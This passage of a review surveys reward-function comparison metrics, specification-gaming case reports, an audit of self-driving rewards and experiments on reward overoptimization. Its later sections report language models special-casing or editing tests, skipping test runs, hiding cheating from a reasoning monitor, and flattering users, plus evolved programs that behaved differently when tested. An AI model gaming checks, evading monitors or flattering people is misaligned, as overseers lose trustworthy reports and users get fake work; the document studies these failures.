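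Gleave and colleagues argued that no distance could provide a lower bound in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment. A small distance in one environment therefore does not imply a small distance in another, though a designer can recompute the distance for each new environment.

On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Estimates in larger environments are rougher. In the robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 out of a maximum of 2, when it should have been 0. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, so the method could still help someone choose among them, but the theorem provides little assurance when an estimate is that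 far off.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

EPIC, DARD and STARC all require a reward to compare against. Benchmarks can supply one, but a designer who had the true reward would normally just use it. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), the score introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, uses a stakeholder's ranking instead. A trajectory is one run of behavior, and the stakeholder may be an expert on the task who knows nothing about RL. Each pair that the stakeholder has compared counts as P if the reward's returns put it in the same order and Q if they put it in the opposite order. The score is

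TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where X counts pairs that only the reward ties and Y those that only the stakeholder ties. This is Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings, and it runs from −1 to 1.

The paper illustrates TAC with a driving example. A reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an average reward of 4, so the reward function favors it over staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward function matches their preferences in the other five of the six comparisons, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The disagreement also shows how to fix the reward function, since a crash penalty above 90 would make it favor staying parked over the gamble.

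Positive scaling of a reward never changes its TAC. For runs without an end, shaping is guaranteed to leave TAC unchanged only if the behaviors in each comparison have the same distribution of starting states. Gleave and colleagues had already found much the same condition. One of their baselines correlated the total returns that two rewards give to the same runs, and when starting states varied, it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. The TAC paper extends the condition to rankings and proves that it is necessary, so it partly duplicates the earlier work, which it cites.

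Eleven RL practitioners tested TAC on a small grid world in which an agent must find food but cannot eat while thirsty. They repeatedly chose between two reward functions after seeing a ranking of 12 trajectories. Their choice was the one that trained better agents in 65% of cases without TAC, 93% with it, and 95% with TAC and a chart. Average workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 without TAC to 1.96 with it and 1.83 with the chart added.

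Two features of the study favored the metric. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the stakeholder was perfectly reliable. Most pairs also contained one passable reward and one hopeless one, which are easier to tell apart than two plausible rewards. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the better reward averaged at least 29 of 200 steps without hunger, while agents trained on the other averaged fewer than 2.

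In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task. Participants tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, using preferences that one of the researchers had given after watching video clips. Agents trained on the final rewards touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time if the participant had seen TAC scores, and 20% of the time otherwise. The group without TAC scores had five people, and its standard error equals its mean, which can only happen if one person's reward accounted for almost all the successful landings. One more success or failure could therefore have changed the result considerably. Participants still adjusted the weights 44 times on average with TAC, compared with 50 without it, which prompted Muslimani and colleagues to turn the score into a training objective for reward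 models.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) needs enough comparisons to be reliable. In the grid world, scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200. But a full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 comparisons, and the design runs in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) collected at most 40. That paper found that TAC reliably predicted which racing agents people would prefer only when the set of preferences was large enough.

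### Benchmarks for language-model reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Its score is the share of pairs in which the model rates the better answer higher. If there are no ties, TAC equals twice this share minus 1. In the driving example, five of six pairs agree, giving an accuracy of 83% and a TAC of 0.67. The two literatures therefore use the same quantity on different scales, and evidence about how well one score predicts training results is also relevant to the other.

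Evidence on whether benchmark scores predict results after RLHF is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, mostly from prompts that earlier benchmarks had not used. For most questions, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four.

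Malik and colleagues tested how well the new scores predicted results in two uses of a reward model. In the first, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model chose one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. In the second, they used 17 of the reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common RL algorithm. Reward models with very low scores tended to produce poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results. Some of the highest scorers did much worse because they came from a different version of the language model than the one being trained, even though both versions shared the same base.

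Later results also show that reward models with similar benchmark scores can lead to very different training outcomes. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model with two reward models of comparable benchmark accuracy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model kept improving in one and collapsed in the other. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a small reward model encouraged longer answers, a form of reward hacking, and that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to better results after training. However, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit individual users, reports a much higher correlation with results after PPO than other benchmarks achieve.

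One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. In their simplest case, the push on an answer is its current probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a mediocre answer has probability 0.5 and reward 0.5, the best answer has probability 0.01 and reward 1, and everything else has reward 0. The average reward is 0.26. The mediocre answer gets a push of 0.12 and the best one only 0.007, so training first concentrates on the mediocre answer and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the error counts against its accuracy, but the mediocre answer's push turns slightly negative and the best answer gains ground.

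Shang and colleagues used this analysis to weight mistakes by the harm they do. Their scores usually predicted results after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Assumptions, citations and authors

All these methods measure agreement with some standard, but they use different standards and so answer different questions.

| Method | Standard of comparison | Main condition for trusting the result |
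|---|---|---|
| EPIC | A known reward | Sensible scores even for impossible steps |
| DARD | A known reward | An accurate model of the environment |
| STARC | A known reward | The same environment in use as in the test |
| TAC | A person's ranking | A reliable person and enough varied behavior |
| RewardBench 2 | Answers labeled right or wrong | A reward model closely related to the model in training |

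When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a stand-in from a large set of human data and comparing other rewards with that. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so using the stand-in changes a reward's measured distance by at most the distance between the stand-in and the true reward. But nobody can measure that distance without the true reward, and the quality of the stand-in is limited by the people who supplied the data. Used this way, EPIC depends on reliable stakeholders much as TAC does.

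Whatever standard a method uses, it can miss flaws that its test data doesn't cover. If none of the ranked trajectories went near Mirage's remote spot, TAC would miss the flaw too. Language-model benchmarks also have this problem, since their fixed answers may not include those a model discovers during training. This may be why they predict the results of choosing among 16 ordinary answers better than the results of RL.

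Alignment researchers as well as RL researchers developed the distance measures. Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Jan Leike, who led the 2018 reward-modeling program, co-wrote EPIC, with support from Open Philanthropy. Joar Skalse was at the Future of Humanity Institute when he led the work on STARC, and Adam Gleave contributed to both EPIC and STARC. DARD came mostly from the Toyota Research Institute and used examples from driving and robotics. TAC was co-written by Knox and others who have studied how RL practitioners design rewards.

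These researchers mostly know each other's work. Gleave and colleagues cite Akrour and colleagues' 2011 paper, which several later papers omit. Wulfe and colleagues cite the 2021 study by Knox and colleagues that proposed eight sanity checks for rewards. The 2025 TAC paper cites EPIC and DARD but not STARC, and the 2026 follow-up cites all three. STARC cites none of the work on reward design by Knox or Serena Booth, who both co-wrote the TAC paper. Some RL papers also put these methods to use. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) uses EPIC as a training objective, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses TAC to compare learned rewards with known ones, which is what Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to do.

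The gap with the language-model benchmarks is wider. Malik and colleagues cite neither EPIC nor TAC. The 2025 TAC paper excludes language-model alignment as too broad and does not cite RewardBench, although published evidence already showed that higher pairwise accuracy could accompany worse results after training.

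## Case reports and audits of faulty reward functions

Much of what researchers know about faulty rewards comes from reports of individual agents that behaved absurdly. In one of the best-known reports, from 1998, RL researchers described a simulated bicycle that rode in circles to collect reward. In another, from 2016, OpenAI described a boat that did the same in a racing game. The RL researchers treated the circling as a problem to solve on the way to a working agent, while OpenAI treated it as a warning about AI safety. Alignment researchers later compiled a list of such cases, about a quarter of which come from ordinary RL work on other subjects. The list can't show how common faulty rewards are. An audit of published rewards for self-driving cars gives better evidence. All nine rewards that the auditors could test for risk tolerated far too many crashes.

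### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal a kilometer away. In a Danish physics magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) explained that the agent learned to balance using only a penalty for falling over, after about 500 falls on average. Randløv added that a trainer need not know how to do a task and only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid.

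In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. Klassen quotes their comment that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". If the reward had been one point for each meter gained, for example, a lap of a circle with a 30-meter radius would have earned about 60 points, and 17 laps would have earned more than the whole ride to the goal.

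Their explanation suggests a remedy, a matching penalty for riding away, and they went on to report an agent that reached its goal. A year later, Ng and colleagues drew the general lesson in their shaping theorem and called such failures well-known "bugs" in reward shaping. Their paper also describes a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. RL researchers thus saw the circling bicycle as a mistake with a known cause and a precise fix.

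In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described agents that OpenAI was training on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that most people would try to win by finishing quickly. The reward was the game's own score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route rather than by making progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

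The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Clark and Amodei did not propose a better score for this game. They suggested ways to rely less on handwritten rewards:

- The agent could imitate human players, who would nearly all try to finish the course.
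- People could rate its runs or share control with it.
- It could train on many similar games and infer that the point of a race is usually to finish.

They did not report trying any of these on the boat, and they warned that a reward inferred from other games could be wrong in a new one. They concluded that, in AI systems generally, designers often can't capture exactly what they want and so use proxies that are easy to measure, sometimes with dangerous results. They referred readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei had co-written earlier that year, but did not mention the bicycle or reward shaping.

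The omission matters less if the two faults were different in kind. Randløv and Alstrøm could define their goal exactly, and they added a bonus to help the agent reach it. OpenAI used a score that someone else had designed for human players, with no separate reward for finishing. A penalty that canceled the bonus would have fixed the bicycle's reward, but canceling the boat's points would have left it with no reward until someone decided what finishing was worth.

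*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the DeepMind post that many later papers cite, nevertheless describes the boat's points as a shaping reward and uses the case to illustrate that shaping can change the best policy unless it is potential-based. This reasonably explains why a game designer would put targets along a route, but it does not match OpenAI's description, in which the score was the entire reward. The post does apply the RL theorem on potential-based shaping to an alignment example that was originally explained without it.

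Other details have changed in retelling. In some later accounts, the bicycle circles its goal instead of its starting point. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near-harms from AI, lists the boat race as Incident 65 and classifies its timing as "post-deployment", although the boat existed only in a video game researchers used for experiments.

### How researchers collected the cases

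Researchers in evolutionary computation had many similar stories, but mostly told them to one another. Their programs generate candidate designs, keep those that score best on a fitness function, and vary them to produce the next generation. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 from 90 submissions. They explain that most such results were never published because researchers saw them as obstacles, and usually fixed the bug and ran the experiment again.

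Several of the anecdotes show that repairing a reward function once may not be enough. Peter Krčah wanted simulated creatures that could jump, and scored each by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that never moved. Krčah then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. The highest-scoring creatures now had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which scored almost ten times as well as real jumping.

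Charles Ofria had a similar problem with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so his system tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop copying during the test. Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only sometimes, so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterward. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line.

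Lehman and colleagues recognized the general problem and cited Goodhart's law, as Amodei and colleagues had in 2016, but they mainly concluded that evolution is creative, even inside a computer. They also found failures useful for debugging. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers for braking aircraft on a carrier and got nearly perfect scores almost at once. The controllers were applying forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed and came out as zero. This gave Feldt the idea of using evolution to test software.

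Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, merged several existing collections into one list in 2018. The announcement, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, restricted the list to behavior that was clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. By April 2020 it had about 60 entries. A copy saved in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62, the newest from 2021. The table below shows roughly how many first appeared in each type of source, though a few could go in more than one row.

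| Origin of the case | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary computation and artificial life | 25 | Krčah's jumping creatures |
| RL work on another subject | 15 | The bicycle |
| Work on AI safety or learning from human feedback | 8 | The boat race |
| RL work on reward design | 2 | The soccer robot |
| Other programs, including hobby projects and commercial games | 12 | A program that paused *Tetris* forever to avoid losing |

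The 15 cases in the second row come from papers or blog posts about research projects that were mainly about something else. A 2017 paper on learning robot skills from little data describes an arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on another block. It earned reward for raising the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. A 2004 paper on teaching RL with Lego robots describes a robot that earned reward for staying on a line. When it reached a curve, it backed up along the straight part by alternating left and right turns. In a 2019 study comparing deep RL with people on Atari games, an agent stayed on the first floor of a building and shot the same enemy repeatedly.

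RL researchers therefore noticed and published these failures, but usually as details of other projects. Alignment researchers and their readers turned them into evidence for a general claim. The list credits the original authors and names whoever pointed out each case in a separate column. The writer Gwern Branwen supplied five of the 15, including the bicycle, and Peter Vamplew and David Ha supplied cases from their own work. Another 14 entries, nearly all in the first row, credit Lehman and colleagues.

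Later authors tend to omit that credit, citing the collection instead of the original reports. Osei, for example, cites the 2020 DeepMind post but not the bicycle study.

A collection of this kind cannot show how often rewards fail, because it doesn't count the agents that behaved well and because people are more likely to remember and submit a funny failure than a dull one. Some sources also appear several times, with Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 and a 2018 paper on learning Atari rewards from people each accounting for three entries. Lehman and colleagues, who are well placed to judge but had asked specifically for accounts of surprises, believe that the gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for is probably the most common source of surprise in their field.

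Krakovna and colleagues give a reason why many cases may go unreported. If a researcher uses an Atari game to test whether an algorithm can get a high score, exploiting a loophole counts as success. The loophole is a problem only for someone who wants the algorithm to do the intended task. Two well-known RL researchers, Hado van Hasselt and Csaba Szepesvári, gave feedback on the post, so the argument had at least some readers in both communities before it appeared.

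### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

An audit starts from a set of papers rather than a set of failures, so it can show what proportion of the papers have a given fault. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on RL for driving. Thirteen were all they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and six came from respected venues focused more on autonomous driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for closer study and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

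The audit applied eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is only a warning that it may have one.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
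| Order of preference | The reward favors a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 failed |
| Loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way the reward encourages | No blatant cases, one mild one |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | The reward counts the same outcome twice | No count |
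| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent performed well | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the task's definition | 9 of 10 failed |

Knox and colleagues found reward shaping that included bonuses for passing other cars and penalties for changing lanes. These are plausible hints about good driving, but they are sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

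The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking spot. Knox and colleagues assume that everyone would prefer the parked car. They calculate each car's return without discounting because they regard discounting as a training aid, not part of the task.

One of the rewards they tested came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each meter of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 for moving completely into the other lane, and 0.00002 for a crash that causes full damage. Suppose a car on a one-kilometer route reaches 60 km/h, leaves its lane and crashes at the halfway point. Its return is

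500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501

The parked car's return is 0, so the reward strongly favors the crash. For parking to score higher than crashing, the crash penalty would have to exceed 501, about 25 million times its current value.

Two rewards passed this check. The third check asks how often a car could crash before the reward would favor staying parked. One of the two, for crossing an intersection, gives a crash −10.1, waiting until time runs out −1, and a successful crossing 0.8. If p is the chance of success, driving and waiting are equally good when

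0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives a success probability p of about 0.83, or roughly five successful crossings per crash. The crossing is about 20 meters long, so a crash about every 110 meters is acceptable under this reward.

The strictest of the nine rewards allows about one crash per kilometer, roughly 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. Their estimate is rough, but even if the true rate for those drivers were 100 times higher, the reward would still allow crashes about 20 times as often. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. (The appendix gives the strictest reward's return for a crash as −515.71, although the listed terms add up to about −2,342. The rate of one crash per kilometer is consistent with the larger penalty.)

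A designer might defend a low crash penalty as necessary for learning. If the penalty is too high, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with an agent that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. They did not test either approach.

It is less clear whether the researchers meant these rewards to specify good driving. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the agent's driving satisfied them. Of the eight closely studied papers with reward shaping, only three reported returns, and most compared trained agents by other measures. This suggests that the reward was often a tool for getting a particular algorithm to work in a simulator, and that the teams judged the driving by some other standard. A team whose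 reward favored a crash over parking might still have rejected a car that behaved that way.

Knox and colleagues recommend stating the true reward and the shaping reward separately, which none of those eight papers did. Without this, readers can't tell whether a published reward is a flawed statement of the goal or just a training aid. The same doubt applies to many entries on Krakovna's list, but not to the bicycle example, where the researchers said they were using shaping, or to the boat example, where OpenAI wrote that it had expected the score to reflect the goal.

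Adjusting rewards by trial and error may also explain why the audit found so few loopholes. Designers would notice a car driving in circles and change the reward before publishing. The one loophole the audit found was less obvious. A racing agent earned reward for staying near the center of the track, and its designers acknowledged that this kept it from taking the fastest line through the bends. Published rewards are therefore also a biased sample, skewed toward failures that are easy to miss.

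The audit draws on both literatures. Knox and colleagues cite the bicycle study, the shaping theorem, the boat race and *Concrete Problems*, and point readers to a web page of specification gaming examples. They object to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because they think these imply that the agent is at fault for correctly optimizing a flawed reward. They later published the audit in *Artificial Intelligence*, a general AI journal.

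### Laboratories' reports on language models

Only one of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy of the list concerns a language model. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a model to write text that people would judge favorably, but a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward. The same mistake also reversed a second term, which kept the text fluent. The model therefore learned to write obscene text in good English. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after the run had finished.

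Companies have since reported cases that can be harder to detect, usually in blog posts or in the documents that accompany a new model. Anyone who plots the bicycle's route can see the circles, but a program that passes all its tests looks like a success until someone reads the code. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that returned the expected answers to particular tests instead of solving the general problem, and occasionally changed the tests themselves. Anthropic noticed this during its evaluations and attributed it to reward hacking in RL training. The model often added a comment that labeled the special case, which made detection easier.

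In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described two shortcuts that a model had learned while training on programming tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other triggered an error that made the testing software skip them. The researchers detected the shortcuts by having a second language model read the first model's written reasoning, which often included its plan. This caught 95% of the cases, compared with 60% when the second model saw only the first one's actions and outputs. The method depends on the model continuing to write out its plans. When the researchers also penalized the model for reasoning about cheating, prolonged training produced a model that still cheated but no longer revealed this in its reasoning.

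Neither method would have caught a fault that OpenAI reported two months later. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Results from its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later, after users complained.

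## Controlled experiments on reward design and reward hacking

Case reports show that reward functions fail, but researchers have to change one thing at a time to learn when. RL researchers have mostly varied the learning algorithm and its settings, and found that a reward tuned for one setup often works badly in another. Safety researchers have mostly varied how strongly an agent optimizes a faulty reward, and found that stronger optimization can first improve and then worsen performance on the true objective. The two results follow the same general pattern, but they are separate findings because a reward can fail in either way without failing in the other.

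### Rewards tuned to one learning setup

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 RL practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They studied the effects of this practice in a food-and-water grid world that came from Singh and colleagues' work on optimal rewards and was later adopted by the TAC study. Food and water are in different corners, and the agent cannot eat while thirsty. Thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

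Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 reward functions with several discount factors and learning rates. Each function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. One function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Averaged over training, agents trained on it were fed for about 47 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 6 with a discount factor of 0.99.

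They then ranked the functions by true performance in each setup and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau-b, the statistic that TAC is based on. A value of 0 means no relation between the rankings.

| Setups compared | Reward functions | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
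| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Six pairings of four algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Chance accounts for some of this disagreement, since each score is an average over only 10 agents. For example, one reward function scored 232,055 with one algorithm, DDQN, and 107 with another, A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap shrank by nearly half but remained large. Comparing two repeats of the same setup would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

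The discount factor is also a special case because it is formally part of the task. Changing it can change which policy is optimal under a reward function, and the reward function may drop in the ranking for that reason. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a related result, that a learned reward may not transfer safely to even a slightly different discount factor. The comparisons of learning rates and algorithms avoid this problem, and most of their correlations are just as low.

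Booth and colleagues worried mainly about unfair comparisons between algorithms. If researchers tune a reward function with one algorithm and then test a second on it, the second may perform worse only because of the tuning. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* reduces this risk by testing each reward function with three algorithms and 18 combinations of settings.

### Mistakes by experts and non-experts

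Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with RL experience, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All the available algorithms could learn from the true objective, a reward of 1 for each fed step, but 97% of participants added shaping rewards.

When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final reward functions had the correct optimal policy, but when food and water were in opposite corners, only 47% did. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. If thirst always returns after 10 steps (the average) and rewards are not discounted, a round trip to food three steps from the water consists of three steps walking at 0.5, seven eating at 1, and three walking back at −0.05. That averages 0.64 per step, which beats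 the 0.5 for staying at the water. If the food is nine steps away, the agent can eat for only one step before thirst returns. The average falls to 0.27, so the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

Most participants (83%) set rewards by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. This resembles confusing means with ends, since not being thirsty is only a means to eating but earns reward for as long as it lasts.

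Booth and colleagues report that 68% of the participants they could assess (15 of 22) had overfit their reward functions. This figure is less convincing than the study's evidence that experts write reward functions whose best policy is wrong. They counted a participant as overfitting if any of their earlier reward functions beat the final one by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, with at least one of three standard algorithms. That margin is only four steps per episode, and someone who tried four functions had nine chances to exceed it. The test also left out the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it does not show that the final function was better even under those conditions.

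Non-experts did fairly well on simpler tasks. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) recruited 15 people online and showed them videos of three tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase. The participants described each task in two ways. For a goal, they listed facts that should be true at the end. For a reward function, they filled in a table of scores for taking certain actions while certain facts were true.

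Participants got 47% of the reward functions right but only 18% of the goals. The usual mistake was to list something that was true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase. When new videos marked the facts that became false, another five people got 73% of the goals and 67% of the reward functions right, so the early advantage for rewards probably came from how the researchers presented the tasks. Fifteen others chose which of three videos matched a description, and were correct 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. Writing a reward function took about 80% longer than writing a goal, and 87% of participants found goals easier.

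With so few participants, finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none. The tasks also had no chance events, and agents could not get stuck in loops collecting a small reward forever, which is what went wrong in many of the experts' designs. The two studies therefore do not show that non-experts match experts.

### More capable agents with faulty proxies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They then varied the agent's capabilities, mainly by making its neural network 100 to 10,000 times larger.

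In the five cases of reward hacking, the true reward fell as capability rose, and in four of them the agent's behavior changed abruptly at some network size. In one traffic case, the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slows the other cars a little, while large networks stop it on the ramp. Suppose all 20 cars would drive at 50 km/h after the merge. If one car stays on the ramp and the other 19 drive at 55 km/h, the average speed rises to 52.25 km/h, but the stopped car never completes its commute.

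Pan and colleagues argue that such jumps make it risky to extrapolate from weaker agents. They tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, but each of their detectors did little better than chance on at least one task. They also found that hacking could occur even when the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated.

Greater capability was not always harmful. In *Riverraid*, larger networks rewarded for surviving without shooting also earned more points, the true reward. The type of mistake in the proxy also seemed to matter. Giving the right quantities the wrong weights caused harm in one of four cases, and measuring the wrong quantity did so in three of four. One of those three is debatable. The insulin agent reduced patients' health risk, which its proxy rewarded, and it counts as misaligned only because Pan and colleagues took the true objective to be the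 cost to a patient with little money.

### Over-optimizing a learned reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same problem in language models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people because human judgments are expensive. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then tracked the gold score as they optimized against a proxy, using either RL or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

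They measured optimization by KL divergence, which indicates how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as its square root, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gains and β the later losses. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, or about 1,400 answers to choose from, and returns to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller losses. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing.

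Unlike Pan and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that larger agents did not exploit the proxy more. Their language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. The two papers do not directly conflict, because Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and both models already followed instructions before RL began.

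Random error in the proxy does not easily explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, further optimization would still raise the gold score, though more slowly than it raised the proxy. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a reward. The programming shortcuts that OpenAI reported in 2025 suggest that this concern was reasonable.

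*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended these results, finding that the RL curve also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fit about as well, so those data give little reason to prefer the logarithmic form.

Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

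√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, more optimization cannot help without more data. The logarithm appears because picking the best of many random options has diminishing returns. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, which raises the limit by only about 25%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain.

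### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* whether the same rise and fall occurs outside language models. They generated small environments and pairs of random rewards, then blended each pair in different proportions to make proxies closer to or further from the true reward. As optimization became stronger, the true return eventually dropped below its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real designers' rewards behave this way.

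Their explanation is geometric and uses visit counts, like the theorem on unhackable proxies. Suppose a robot faces two choices equally often, whether to mop and whether to use bleach. It chooses to mop a fraction x of the time and to use bleach a fraction y of the time. The proxy reward is 2x + y, but the owner dislikes bleach, so the true reward is 2x − y. Training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which increases x twice as fast as y.

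| Point in training | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Robot always mops | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

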